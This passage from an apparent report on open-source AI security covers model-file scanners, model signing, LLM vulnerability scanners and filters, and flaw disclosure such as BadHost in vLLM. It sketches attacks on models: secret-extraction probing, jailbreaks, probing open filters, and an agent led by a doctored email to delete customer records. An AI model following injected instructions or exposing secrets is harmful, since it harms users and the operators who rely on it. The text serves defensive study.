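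The developers of a new scanner usually also choose how to test it. *DITTO* (2026) presents a scanner that considers how a model is meant to be used, and compares it with Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling on 1,051 models, 92 of them malicious. The harmless models are a demanding test because they include files that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe or had not scanned. But the malicious ones come from the PickleBall team's collection and from earlier studies. The ModelShield and DITTO papers draw on some of the same attacks, so if both favoured the same method, they would not be independent confirmations.

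DITTO's evaluation also counts how many files each scanner manages to examine. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), an earlier paper, shows why this matters. It looked at 13,466 model files on Hugging Face in formats that can run code. The hub's scanner had flagged 5,137 of them, or 38%. It missed the rest mainly because it covered only pickle and related formats, and just 301 of the 8,329 missed files used plain pickle. The study counted files in risky formats, whether or not they contained attacks, so it does not show that 62% of attacks got through. It does show that a scanner can work well on the formats it covers and still leave users exposed to attacks in others.

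By 2025, Hugging Face displayed results from several scanners, including the open-source Picklescan and commercial products from Protect AI and JFrog. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested these three on a small set of specially made attack files. Protect AI and JFrog each caught some of the attacks and missed others. Picklescan caught none, because it classified every file as something other than a pickle, including one that was a pickle. Most of the files were in other formats, which Picklescan was not designed to scan.

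Hugging Face shows users the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. This helped in at least one case where only Protect AI had detected the attack, but it also increases false alarms. If two scanners each miss 40% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 16% of attacks but wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless files. In practice, scanners that work from similar lists tend to miss the same files, which makes the gain smaller, so a hub does best to combine scanners that use different methods.

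### Signing a model

Scanners look at what is in a file. A signature tells the user who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. OpenSSF's working group on AI and machine learning developed a common way to sign models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It takes four steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of each file in the model's folder. A hash is a short string that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
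2. The program writes the name and hash of every file into a list, the manifest. It can cover the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. One signature covers all the files.
4. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

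Signing and checking a model takes little time. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the documentation for an early release, reports a single run with a 14-gigabyte model. Signing took about two seconds on a server with 48 processors and two minutes on a small machine with two. Checking took about as long.

Keeping a private key secret for years is hard. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing software, lets publishers avoid having to do so. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, recommends this method as the default for models. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry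 in the log.

A valid signature does not prove that a model is safe. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) describes how attackers who tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds went unnoticed for months, partly because the altered files carried a valid certificate. Pearcy concludes that users should scan models as well as check signatures. His employer, HiddenLayer, helped write the signing specification and sells a scanner, so it benefits from both recommendations, but the SolarWinds case supports his conclusion.

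A signature also doesn't show that the publisher is honest. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that users must decide whom they trust before they check anything. A publisher can sign a false statement about a model, and users who find out can only trust that publisher less. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, someone who takes over a publisher's account can also get certificates in the publisher's name. These certificates will appear in the log, but someone has to check it to notice them.

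Publishers sometimes sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through these unsigned files and leaves the weights alone. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and settings as code they can edit freely.

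### The model that people actually run

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the file its developer signed. Quantizing rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and someone other than the developer usually does this. That person can sign the copy, but the signature does not prove that the copy was honestly made from the original. To check this, someone else would have to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

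*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could repeat the conversion that produced popular quantized models. It covered the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a format for such models, excluding two that contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights were usually available, and 148 repositories met the paper's test for retrievable inputs. The missing information was the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the conversion program. GGUF has no field for this information, so the result is partly due to the format rather than careless publishers.

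The authors then tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main quantized files from the published details alone. Once they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each tensor, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five matched on another.

The problem seems fixable. A single compiler setting produced identical files on all the machines tested and worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure. It is not the default in llama.cpp, the open-source program that most of these files are made for. If its maintainers changed the default and added a field to the format, every later publisher would benefit without doing anything. Open-source developers have solved a similar problem in the Debian operating system, where volunteers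 can now rebuild over 96% of packages and get the same bytes. However, a perfect match would only prove that the conversion was honest. Any hidden flaw in the original weights would also be in the copy.

### How a language-model scanner works

A model from a trustworthy source, in a safe format, can still reveal secrets or follow an attacker's instructions. Scanners for language models test for these failures. NVIDIA publishes one called garak. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, publishes PyRIT.

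Both scanners send the model a hostile prompt, collect the response and use a detector to decide whether the attack worked. After repeating this with many prompts, they report a score, usually the share of attacks that succeeded. For example, suppose a developer puts a made-up password in a model's instructions and tells the model to keep it secret. The scanner asks for the password in 500 different ways, and the detector searches each response for it. If the password appears in 15 responses, the score is 3%.

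Searching a response for a known password is much easier than deciding whether the response would really help someone commit fraud. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), an early comparison of four scanners, describes their different approaches. Garak had the widest coverage, with more than 20 attack-detector pairs, and relied largely on matching text. PyRIT used one language model to write attacks and another to judge the responses. Giskard combined these two approaches, and Meta's CyberSecEval checked code against rules written by its security experts. The tools have changed in the two years since the comparison.

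Text matching takes little computing power and gives the same answer every time. But a detector that looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" will misclassify responses when a model refuses in unusual words, or apologises and then helps anyway. A language model can classify responses by meaning, but its verdicts may vary between runs, and the text it is judging may mislead it. Both tools include ways to check a detector's verdicts. Garak's report includes every prompt, response and verdict, so a person can review a sample. PyRIT includes an explanation with each verdict and a method for testing the judging model.

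### What detector errors do to a score

Suppose a scanner collects 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless ones. The scanner will report 125 cases, of which 80 are real and 45 are false, and miss 20. The developer retrains the model, the number of harmful responses falls to 10, and the scan runs again.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
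|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful responses caught | 80 | 8 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 45 | about 50 |
| Total reported | 125 | about 58 |
| Share of reports that are real | 64% | 14% |

The model has become ten times safer on this test, but the reported number has only halved because most of what the scanner now reports is its own error. A model's score depends more on the detector as the model gets safer.

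If the developer knows the detector's error rates, a simple formula corrects the score. Let *r* be the share of responses reported, *s* the share of harmful responses that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags. The true share of harmful responses is

*h* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the first scan, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct. But the result is sensitive to the error rates. If the developer believed *f* was 8%, the estimate would drop to about 6%.

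People have to label responses by hand to measure these rates, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If 200 hand-labelled responses include 20 harmful ones and the detector catches 16, the estimated detection rate is 80%, give or take about 18 percentage points. Communities could help by sharing large sets of labelled responses. Without them, two scanners can give very different scores to the same model, and nobody can tell which is more accurate.

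### Filters around a model

Developers cannot train every weakness out of a model, so many put filters around it. An input filter examines each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter examines the response before it reaches the user. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for adding such checks to an application. A check can be a fixed rule, such as one that blocks anything resembling a credit card number, or a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to be an attack. Developers can use a classifier from another source, such as Shieldstral, which Mistral released with open weights in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

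A classifier estimates the probability that a text is an attack, and the developer sets the threshold above which the filter blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. Because attacks are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter blocks are legitimate. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. The filter stops 900 attacks and misses 100, but it also blocks 9,990 legitimate requests, so only about 8% of the requests it blocks are attacks.

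Uber has released key parts of ADR, a system that monitors AI agents. NVIDIA reports that ADR covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give Uber's staff 2,000 pointless warnings daily. To limit this, ADR runs a lightweight check on everything and investigates only the most likely threats in depth. This reduces the work but adds another way to miss an attack, because anything that passes the first check gets no further investigation.

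Adding an output filter to an input filter helps less than their separate miss rates suggest, because attackers look for texts that get past both, and filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. If each filter missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both.

An attacker can download an open filter and try thousands of texts against it in private, while the provider of a closed filter can limit the number of attempts and may notice someone who keeps probing. Defenders can test an open filter just as freely, but Anderson's symmetry holds only if repairs are quick. Once defenders find a text that gets through, someone has to retrain the filter and every user has to install the new version, while a closed service can update its filter for all customers at once. But a hospital, for example, can run an open filter without sending patients' records to a vendor,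 and can adjust it to medical language that a general filter might block.

### Model Risk Bench

Every scanner and filter depends on someone's definition of harm. On 1 December 2026, at a conference in Washington, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that includes shared definitions. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and partners from the Open Secure AI Alliance and published it on GitHub. It contains a list of risks, tests for them and methods for training models further to reduce them. Other contributors include Cisco, Hugging Face and Scale AI.

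NVIDIA intends companies to use the tools in a cycle. They choose a model, test it, train it to correct the weaknesses and test it again. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*, a Chinese news report on the launch, describes contributions from Cisco and Goodfire. Cisco supplied models and tools for checking code, tool calls, personal data and a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is working with NVIDIA on monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity, so that developers need not rely only on the model's refusals.

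Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks into its Safety Index, which covers both open-weight and closed models. The index tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Publishing a test, rather than only its score, lets outsiders read the definitions, rerun the test and point out mistakes. It also lets two companies compare results without first arguing over what they measured. But publishing a test does not validate it. Validating it would require evidence that models with better scores are successfully attacked less often in use, which a new set of tools cannot yet have.

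A developer who trains a model on the weaknesses a test reveals, then repeats the same test, may only have taught the model to pass it. Developers can guard against this by keeping some attacks out of the training and using them only for the final measurement. But because the tests are public, those attacks may still end up in the training data of later models, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

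NVIDIA and Microsoft also have an interest in the results. NVIDIA releases its own open-weight models, Nemotron, and helped write the list of risks that an outside index now uses to compare models. NVIDIA's role does not make the list biased, and anyone can read it to check, but it would be more credible if people with no models to sell decided what goes into the next version.

### From test scores to real attacks

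A scanner usually tries each attack a limited number of times, but attackers can keep going. If an attack works 2% of the time, a scanner that tries it once will probably report that the model resisted. Someone who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Against an agent that can transfer money, one success may be enough. A useful report would therefore give the chance of success after many attempts as well as the average for one.

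A stored list of prompts also can't reproduce the way attackers change their methods when they fail. MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, has partly addressed this problem with a standard test for jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safety limits. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* argues that many benchmarks test a model's basic safety but not how it holds up against people trying to get around its safeguards. The jailbreak test is closer to real conditions, but its developers still have to choose the attacks in advance, and a determined attacker will look for one they did not include.

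The risk also depends on the system around the model. A jailbroken chatbot with no access to tools can produce harmful text, while the same model inside an agent might delete a company's files unless the agent's permissions prevent it. A scan of the model alone gives both cases the same score. A model with a poor score may also be fairly safe in an application that lets it do very little. Developers therefore need to scan the complete application and repeat the scan whenever they change the model, the instructions or the tools. Microsoft's RAMPART is meant to make this routine by turning past attacks and incidents into tests that run each time the software changes.

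Even an accurate scanner reduces the security gap only if someone acts on its reports. A company that runs garak once before launch and files the results without acting on them is no more secure. Laboratory tests cannot measure how much the tools improve security in practice, but records from companies that use them could, if they showed how many warnings staff investigated, how many were real, how long repairs took and which attacks the tools missed.

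### Who keeps the tools going

Attackers' methods change, so a scanner or filter becomes less effective if nobody updates it. An abandoned one may be worse than none, because its users think they are protected. A scanner with access to a company's models and passwords is also a tempting target for attackers.

NVIDIA controls both garak and NeMo Guardrails, and Microsoft controls PyRIT, so each tool depends on one company's continued interest. Model signing has broader backing. People at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer wrote its specification, and it belongs to an OpenSSF working group. Version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April 2025, and the formal specification followed in June. By July 2025, NVIDIA was signing all the models it published in its own catalogue, and Google was trying the method on its Kaggle hub. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) presents both as early successes,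 with PyTorch still to come. A second version in development is meant to combine the growing number of separate signed statements about a model. Signing helps users only if the software that loads the model checks the signature.

When safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, the Linux Foundation took over its trademark, code repository and governance. The project now has written rules for how anyone can become a maintainer, but two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. NVIDIA expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA will pay the lead maintainers of the most common safe model format and own the hub that scans other people's files, in addition to garak and NeMo Guardrails. Because of the transfer, NVIDIA could not simply close safetensors or take its name, though it would not be obliged to keep paying the two maintainers, who know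 the code best.

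## How flaws are reported, fixed and published

Open-source projects have an established procedure for handling the flaws that scanners and audits find. It relies on each flaw having an identifiable cause in identifiable versions of a program, but a model can misbehave without any such cause. People using AI also now find ordinary flaws faster than many maintainers can fix them.

### One flaw from report to release

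According to OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026), a senior expert at the security company X41 D-Sec found a serious flaw through manual analysis while auditing the serving engine vLLM. OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source software, managed the work, and the Alpha-Omega Project paid for it. The flaw, later named BadHost, let an attacker use a vLLM server without the API key, the password its operator had set.

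The cause was in Starlette, a library that vLLM and much other AI software use to handle web requests. Every request contains a path, which identifies the function the sender wants, and a Host header, which names the server. Starlette joined the two into a full address without checking that the Host was a valid name, then split that address to recover the path. In a web address, anything after a question mark is not part of the path.

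Suppose an attacker requests `/v1/models` with the host set to `foo?`. The joined address is `foo?/v1/models`, and its path is empty. vLLM required a key only when the path began with `/v1`, so it let the request through. Starlette then used the original path to route the request, so the attacker reached the protected function.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | X41 and another researcher report the flaw to Starlette |
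| 22 May | The Starlette flaw becomes public, and GitHub reserves a CVE number for vLLM six hours later |
| 26 May | OSTIF warns that users are slow to update |
| 2 June | The vLLM flaw becomes public |
| 16 June | GitHub's advisory database lists the vLLM flaw |
| 22 June | The CVE record for vLLM appears |
| 23 June | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds that attack code exists and that attackers could automate its use |

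In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, the other researcher, nic-lovin, dates both reports to about the same time. The later dates come from OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* (2026), OSTIF's *Disclosing the BADHOST Vulnerability in Starlette* (2026), CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)*, CIRCL's *vLLM* (2026) and MITRE's official CVE record, *vLLM* (2026). Starlette 1.0.1 and vLLM 0.22.0 contain the fixes.

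About three months passed between the first reports and publication. The CVE record for the vLLM flaw appeared 20 days after the flaw was published, so software that checks only CVE records would not have alerted a company during that time. The company could already have protected itself by updating Starlette or putting a stricter web server in front of vLLM. OSTIF says nginx, Apache and Cloudflare reject the malformed header by default.

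AI tools often come in packages that contain their own copy of the Starlette library, which made updating it harder. An operator might install the new version on a machine and leave an old one running inside such a package.

vLLM's normal procedure is more orderly. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, finders report flaws privately through GitHub. A vulnerability management team then confirms the flaw, works out a repair with the finder and the maintainers, drafts an advisory (a public notice about the flaw) and arranges for the advisory and the repair to come out together. Under the project's security policy, developers repair critical and high-severity flaws in a private copy of the code. vLLM may also warn vendors that ship the software, typically a few days before release. Developers repair lesser flaws in public without an embargo, because vLLM expects open review to speed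 up the work.

The vLLM team could not follow this plan for BadHost on its own, because Starlette's maintainer controlled the underlying fix, which thousands of other projects also needed. OSTIF calls this a "responsibility gap". The maintainer had no obligation to those projects and was already handling many other security reports. If he had declined to fix the flaw, each project would have had to protect itself.

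In another case, a PyTorch component listened for connections on every network a machine belonged to, even when vLLM specified a private one. PyTorch's developers received a private report but declined to change the behaviour because they considered it intentional, so vLLM's developers wrote a workaround, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026). Other projects whose developers expected PyTorch to use only the specified network would have needed their own workarounds.

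### Why severity ratings disagree

Most projects rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgements into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw whose effects stay within one system is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *L* × *P* × *U*

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the damage to the confidentiality of data, to its integrity and to the availability of the service. Each is 0.56 for high damage and 0 for none. The other letters describe how easily an attacker can reach the program, how complex the attack is, whether it needs an account and whether a user has to help.

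The vLLM record for BadHost lists high damage to confidentiality and availability and none to integrity. The attacker needs only a network connection, so *V*, *L*, *P* and *U* take their highest values of 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. The two parts of the formula come to 5.18 and 3.89, which gives a score of 9.1, rated "critical".

X41 rated the same mistake in Starlette with a newer version of CVSS and arrived at 7, or "high". X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) rates the damage to Starlette itself as none and the damage to the systems that depend on it as high. OSTIF complained that the rating in Starlette's own advisory severely understated the danger to those systems. The damage depends on what downstream software does with the mistaken address, as SecWest's *BadHost* explains, so a website without passwords might lose nothing.

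The finder, the library's maintainer and a vendor can all rate a flaw's severity honestly and still disagree. Red Hat, which sells supported open-source software, warns in *CVE-2025-46570* that its scores may differ from others because they depend on the software's version and how a vendor built it. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson write in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI tools tend to inflate severity because they have little information about how a particular organisation has set up its software. Users who prioritise repairs by the published score alone may fix flaws in the wrong order.

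### Security policies and CVE numbers

Someone who finds a flaw first has to know where to report it. Many projects explain this in a file called SECURITY.md at the top level of their code repository. Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend that a project use this file to explain how it handles reports and to offer a private channel for them. They also suggest that the project document what a report must contain and which uses of the software it considers unsafe. For example, if a serving engine's developers have already told users never to expose a certain port to the internet, they can quickly reject a report of an attack through that port.

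Only organisations authorised by the CVE programme, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign a CVE number. GitHub is one, and it assigned the numbers for both vLLM flaws described in detail here. A small project can request a number from GitHub while drafting its advisory, so it does not need to become an authority itself.

A flaw can receive a CVE even if the maintainers do not agree that it exists. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-568* (2026), which covers a vLLM flaw, includes a notice that the vLLM team took no part in analysing the report or deciding to assign a CVE. Most reports never get a CVE number. huntr, a site that pays rewards for flaws in AI software, lists vLLM reports with outcomes such as "not applicable", "informative" and "spam" alongside one that received a CVE. The number of reports can therefore differ greatly from the number of CVEs, and neither is the number of flaws that the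 maintainers have confirmed.

### A repair that needed repairing

In autumn 2025, researchers at AXION found that vLLM could crash, or possibly run an attacker's code, when it processed prompt embeddings, which are numbers that a user sends in place of text. vLLM had relied on PyTorch to reject malformed data, but PyTorch 2.8.0 turned that check off by default. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) credits the researchers with coordinated disclosure.

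GitHub reserved a CVE number for a flaw in vLLM on 7 October and published the record 45 days later, according to MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025). The record lists a severity score of 8.8 and a fix in version 0.11.1. The score would have been 9.8 if attackers had not needed an account on the server.

The fix only turned prompt embeddings off by default. On 8 January 2026, a second advisory, listed in GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), called the fix insufficient because anyone who turned the feature back on was still exposed. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* lists every version from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0 as vulnerable.

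The developers later added a safeguard that switched on PyTorch's check while vLLM loaded the data, then restored the old setting. But the setting applied to the whole program, so if vLLM processed two parts of a request at the same time, one could switch the check off before the other had finished. NixOS's *vLLM* lists this as another incomplete fix for the original flaw, corrected in version 0.26.0.

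Outsiders could find these mistakes because the repairs were public, which supports the case for open review. But a tally that counted the flaw as fixed in November 2025 would have been wrong for users who had turned the feature on.

### When the flaw is in the model's behaviour

If a researcher finds that a certain kind of question makes a model reveal private data from its instructions, she can report it, but the rest of the procedure depends on facts she may not have. The behaviour comes from billions of weights together with the model's instructions, its randomness settings and the software around it, rather than from any line of code.

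Confirming the report is also harder. If the attack works 3% of the time, a maintainer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it succeed. He would need 99 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. After retraining, 99 failures in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of about 3%, so he could not safely close the report. Roughly 1,000 failures in a row would lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.3%, but only for the wording he tested.

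A software patch may change a few lines of code, but retraining a model to fix a flaw changes weights throughout the model and can bring back old problems or make it refuse harmless requests. Adding a filter is quicker but leaves the flaw in the model. The developer of an open-weight model also has to reach people who run modified and quantized copies, who can't update those copies by installing the developer's new version.

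Several companies' models may share a weakness, because developers train them on similar text and attackers can reuse prompts. A CVE record lists affected products and versions, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on six companies' models may not know which others are affected. A company that hosts its model can also change it without giving it a new version number. All six companies would have to keep the jailbreak secret until the slowest had finished retraining.

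In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a procedure for such cases. A developer would first extend the model's public documentation to define its purpose and intended behavior. People could then report departures from that definition even if no attacker was involved. An automated process would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes between finders and developers. The procedure's scope could grow as people discovered new kinds of harm. The panel would be most useful when a developer replies that the model is working as intended, as PyTorch's developers did about their network setting, but only if developers had agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

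*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on outside researchers. It calls for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept more than security flaws, and legal protection for people who test a model in good faith. It also proposes a shared system that passes a report to every developer whose model may have the same flaw. The shared system would spare the researcher in the example from contacting six companies, but it would also give more people the details of a working attack.

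Both proposals make reporting easier without making retraining faster, so they would help most with flaws that a filter, a change of instructions or tighter permissions can contain.

### Sharing incidents through SAFE

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for sharing information about past incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

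Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially. SAFE would notify others who might be affected, review the whole system, including its tools, monitoring and human operators, and look for safeguards that failed repeatedly. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems, with independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings.

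For example, an agent at an insurance company might read a doctored email and delete a customer's records. The company could report that the model followed instructions in the email, that the agent had permission to delete records and that no alarm went off. If ten other firms reported the same excessive permission, SAFE could publish a test for it without naming any of them. A CVE would not fit this case, because each program might have worked as designed.

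The contributors modeled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots have a personal incentive to use that system because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The SAFE announcement promises learning instead of blame, but no comparable protection from regulators or lawsuits. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against reporting the most instructive incidents.

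SAFE was still a request for comments when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September. NVIDIA's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, described SAFE to Infosecurity Magazine as the alliance's first accomplishment. That description seems generous until companies have submitted incidents and others have changed something as a result.

### The growth in AI-found reports

At first, maintainers complained mainly about bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended the project's paid bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving so many low-quality AI-generated reports. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem changed that spring, when better models began to find large numbers of real flaws. He added that critics such as Stenberg had since come to see the value of AI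 tools.

The team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told the magazine in August that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April, according to OpenSSF (2026). Torvalds said in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws.

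A backlog can grow quickly at these rates. If a team receives 70 messages a month and can deal with 40, it will have 180 waiting after half a year, and a new message will wait four and a half months. That is longer than the 90 days that finders customarily allow before they publish. Some allow more, but the wait would also exceed the 120 days that Trend's Zero Day Initiative gave for a vLLM flaw, which it reported on 25 March 2026 with a deadline of 23 July, according to vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30098* (2026).

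According to Anthropic's figures, few findings had led to fixes by June 2026. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that one of the company's models had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings by the model | 23,019 |
| Estimated by Anthropic to be of high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Reported to projects | 1,596, in 281 projects |
| Patched | 97 |

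Anthropic had reported about 7% of the 23,019 findings, and projects had patched about 6% of those reported. The figures do not include how many maintainers had confirmed. Some of the 1,499 unpatched reports may have been mistaken, some were probably duplicates, and others may have arrived only days before the count, so the number does not measure neglect. The findings are also not all known vulnerabilities, because someone still has to check what a model reports.

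Outsiders could check very little of this. Details were available for only 27 of the 1,611 entries on Anthropic's public dashboard, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but the council argues that it could publish totals by type of flaw, cost of discovery and speed of response without endangering anyone. Those totals would help outsiders tell whether the delay comes from false findings, slow reporting or overworked maintainers.

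Open-source projects have only begun to write rules for AI-assisted security reports. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 open-source policies on AI contributions. Almost all (98.2%) covered code, but only 31.3% covered issues, bugs and security reports, and these tended to set stricter rules for reports than for code. The sample came mainly from the most popular projects on GitHub, so small libraries may offer even less guidance.

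### How Akrites would handle a report

Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared response team, is an attempt to deal with the backlog before it reaches the maintainers. In their founding letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, its members argue that when dozens of companies scan the same library separately, they bury its maintainers in noise. Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, described the process to Infosecurity Magazine:

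1. Akrites takes in reports from its members and from AI tools. A reporter who wants help must submit a patch.
2. The response team ranks the reports by lists that the members define.
3. Engineers check that the attack works and examine the tests and the suggested patch.
4. A language model helps them to find duplicates.
5. The team sets an embargo according to the upstream project's policy.
6. Engineers contact the maintainers and submit the patch for review.
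7. Akrites publishes the details once the maintainers have accepted the patch and the embargo has ended.
8. The team measures the results and adjusts its automation.

The patch requirement makes the person who finds a flaw help fix it, and discourages people from pasting a chatbot's output into a form. "Just finding the problem is not useful," Robinson said. The requirement may also exclude a researcher who can demonstrate an attack but doesn't know the code well enough to repair it. In their general guide, Aniszczyk and colleagues, who include Robinson, ask researchers for a patch only "wherever possible". That seems a better rule for a small project that receives few reports.

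A patch can also create work for maintainers. OpenSSF warns that AI patches often fix the symptom but not the cause, break neighbouring features or introduce a new flaw. Its guide calls for automated tests and human review of every AI patch. Akrites can do some of this checking, but the maintainers still have to decide whether they want to maintain the code for years.

The ranking in the second step will favour Akrites' members, because priority will go to reports from Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) and Athena (Chainguard), two services that repair open-source software for customers. This fits Varian's account of large users paying for the work they need most. A flaw in a library that only universities use might wait, though universities would still benefit from repairs to the software they share with banks.

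Each member must pay a fee and contribute one to ten engineers, so the more than 20 founding members should supply roughly 20 to 200 engineers. Robinson has designed the system to take tens of thousands of reports and produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. If 100 patches a day went to projects whose maintainers could review only 60, the backlog would move from Akrites to the maintainers.

Many projects have nobody to receive a patch. Robinson estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. Akrites promises to act as maintainer of last resort for those that are critical. It also intends to judge itself by how many patches users install, which is a stricter standard than how many it publishes. To do this, it will need data from the operators of banks, phone networks and other systems that a response team cannot inspect.

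By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and Robinson estimated that 30% were duplicates. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reported that members were still testing and auditing the platform, which builds on a system from Carnegie Mellon University. Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, which had not joined any of the new coalitions, told Infosecurity Magazine that announcing a community project was much easier than running disclosure at scale. He wanted to see proof in public disclosures and in the experience of researchers who report flaws.

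### The Linux kernel's rule and the case for embargoes

The kernel's developers responded differently to duplicate reports. According to It's FOSS, Torvalds merged rewritten instructions for reporting security bugs in late 2026. Anyone who finds a bug with AI's help must treat it as public from the start. The reporter posts the fix and a description of it on the open mailing lists, leaving out how to exploit the bug, and sends the report and the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) to the maintainers privately.

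The developers reason that several researchers tend to find such a bug on the same day and that others are probably already working on an attack. An embargo would therefore delay the fix without keeping the bug secret. Fixes posted to the open lists also go through automated tests and wider review, which privately submitted fixes skip. Even other bugs are usually kept secret for no more than seven days. A first-time reporter must send a single report and wait until someone confirms that it is well prepared before sending more.

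Akrites' members start from much the same facts and call confidentiality "non-negotiable". In their letter, they describe an undisclosed flaw in a popular package as a weapon and note that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its published patch. In one example reported by the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team said its Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

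A rough calculation brings out where the two sides differ. Suppose developers need *Tₑ* days to release a repair under embargo and *Tₒ* days if they work in public. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently at the start of the embargo, *s* the daily harm from secret attacks and *m* the daily harm once anyone can study the posted fix. The embargo does less harm before release if

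*q · s · Tₑ* < *m · Tₒ*

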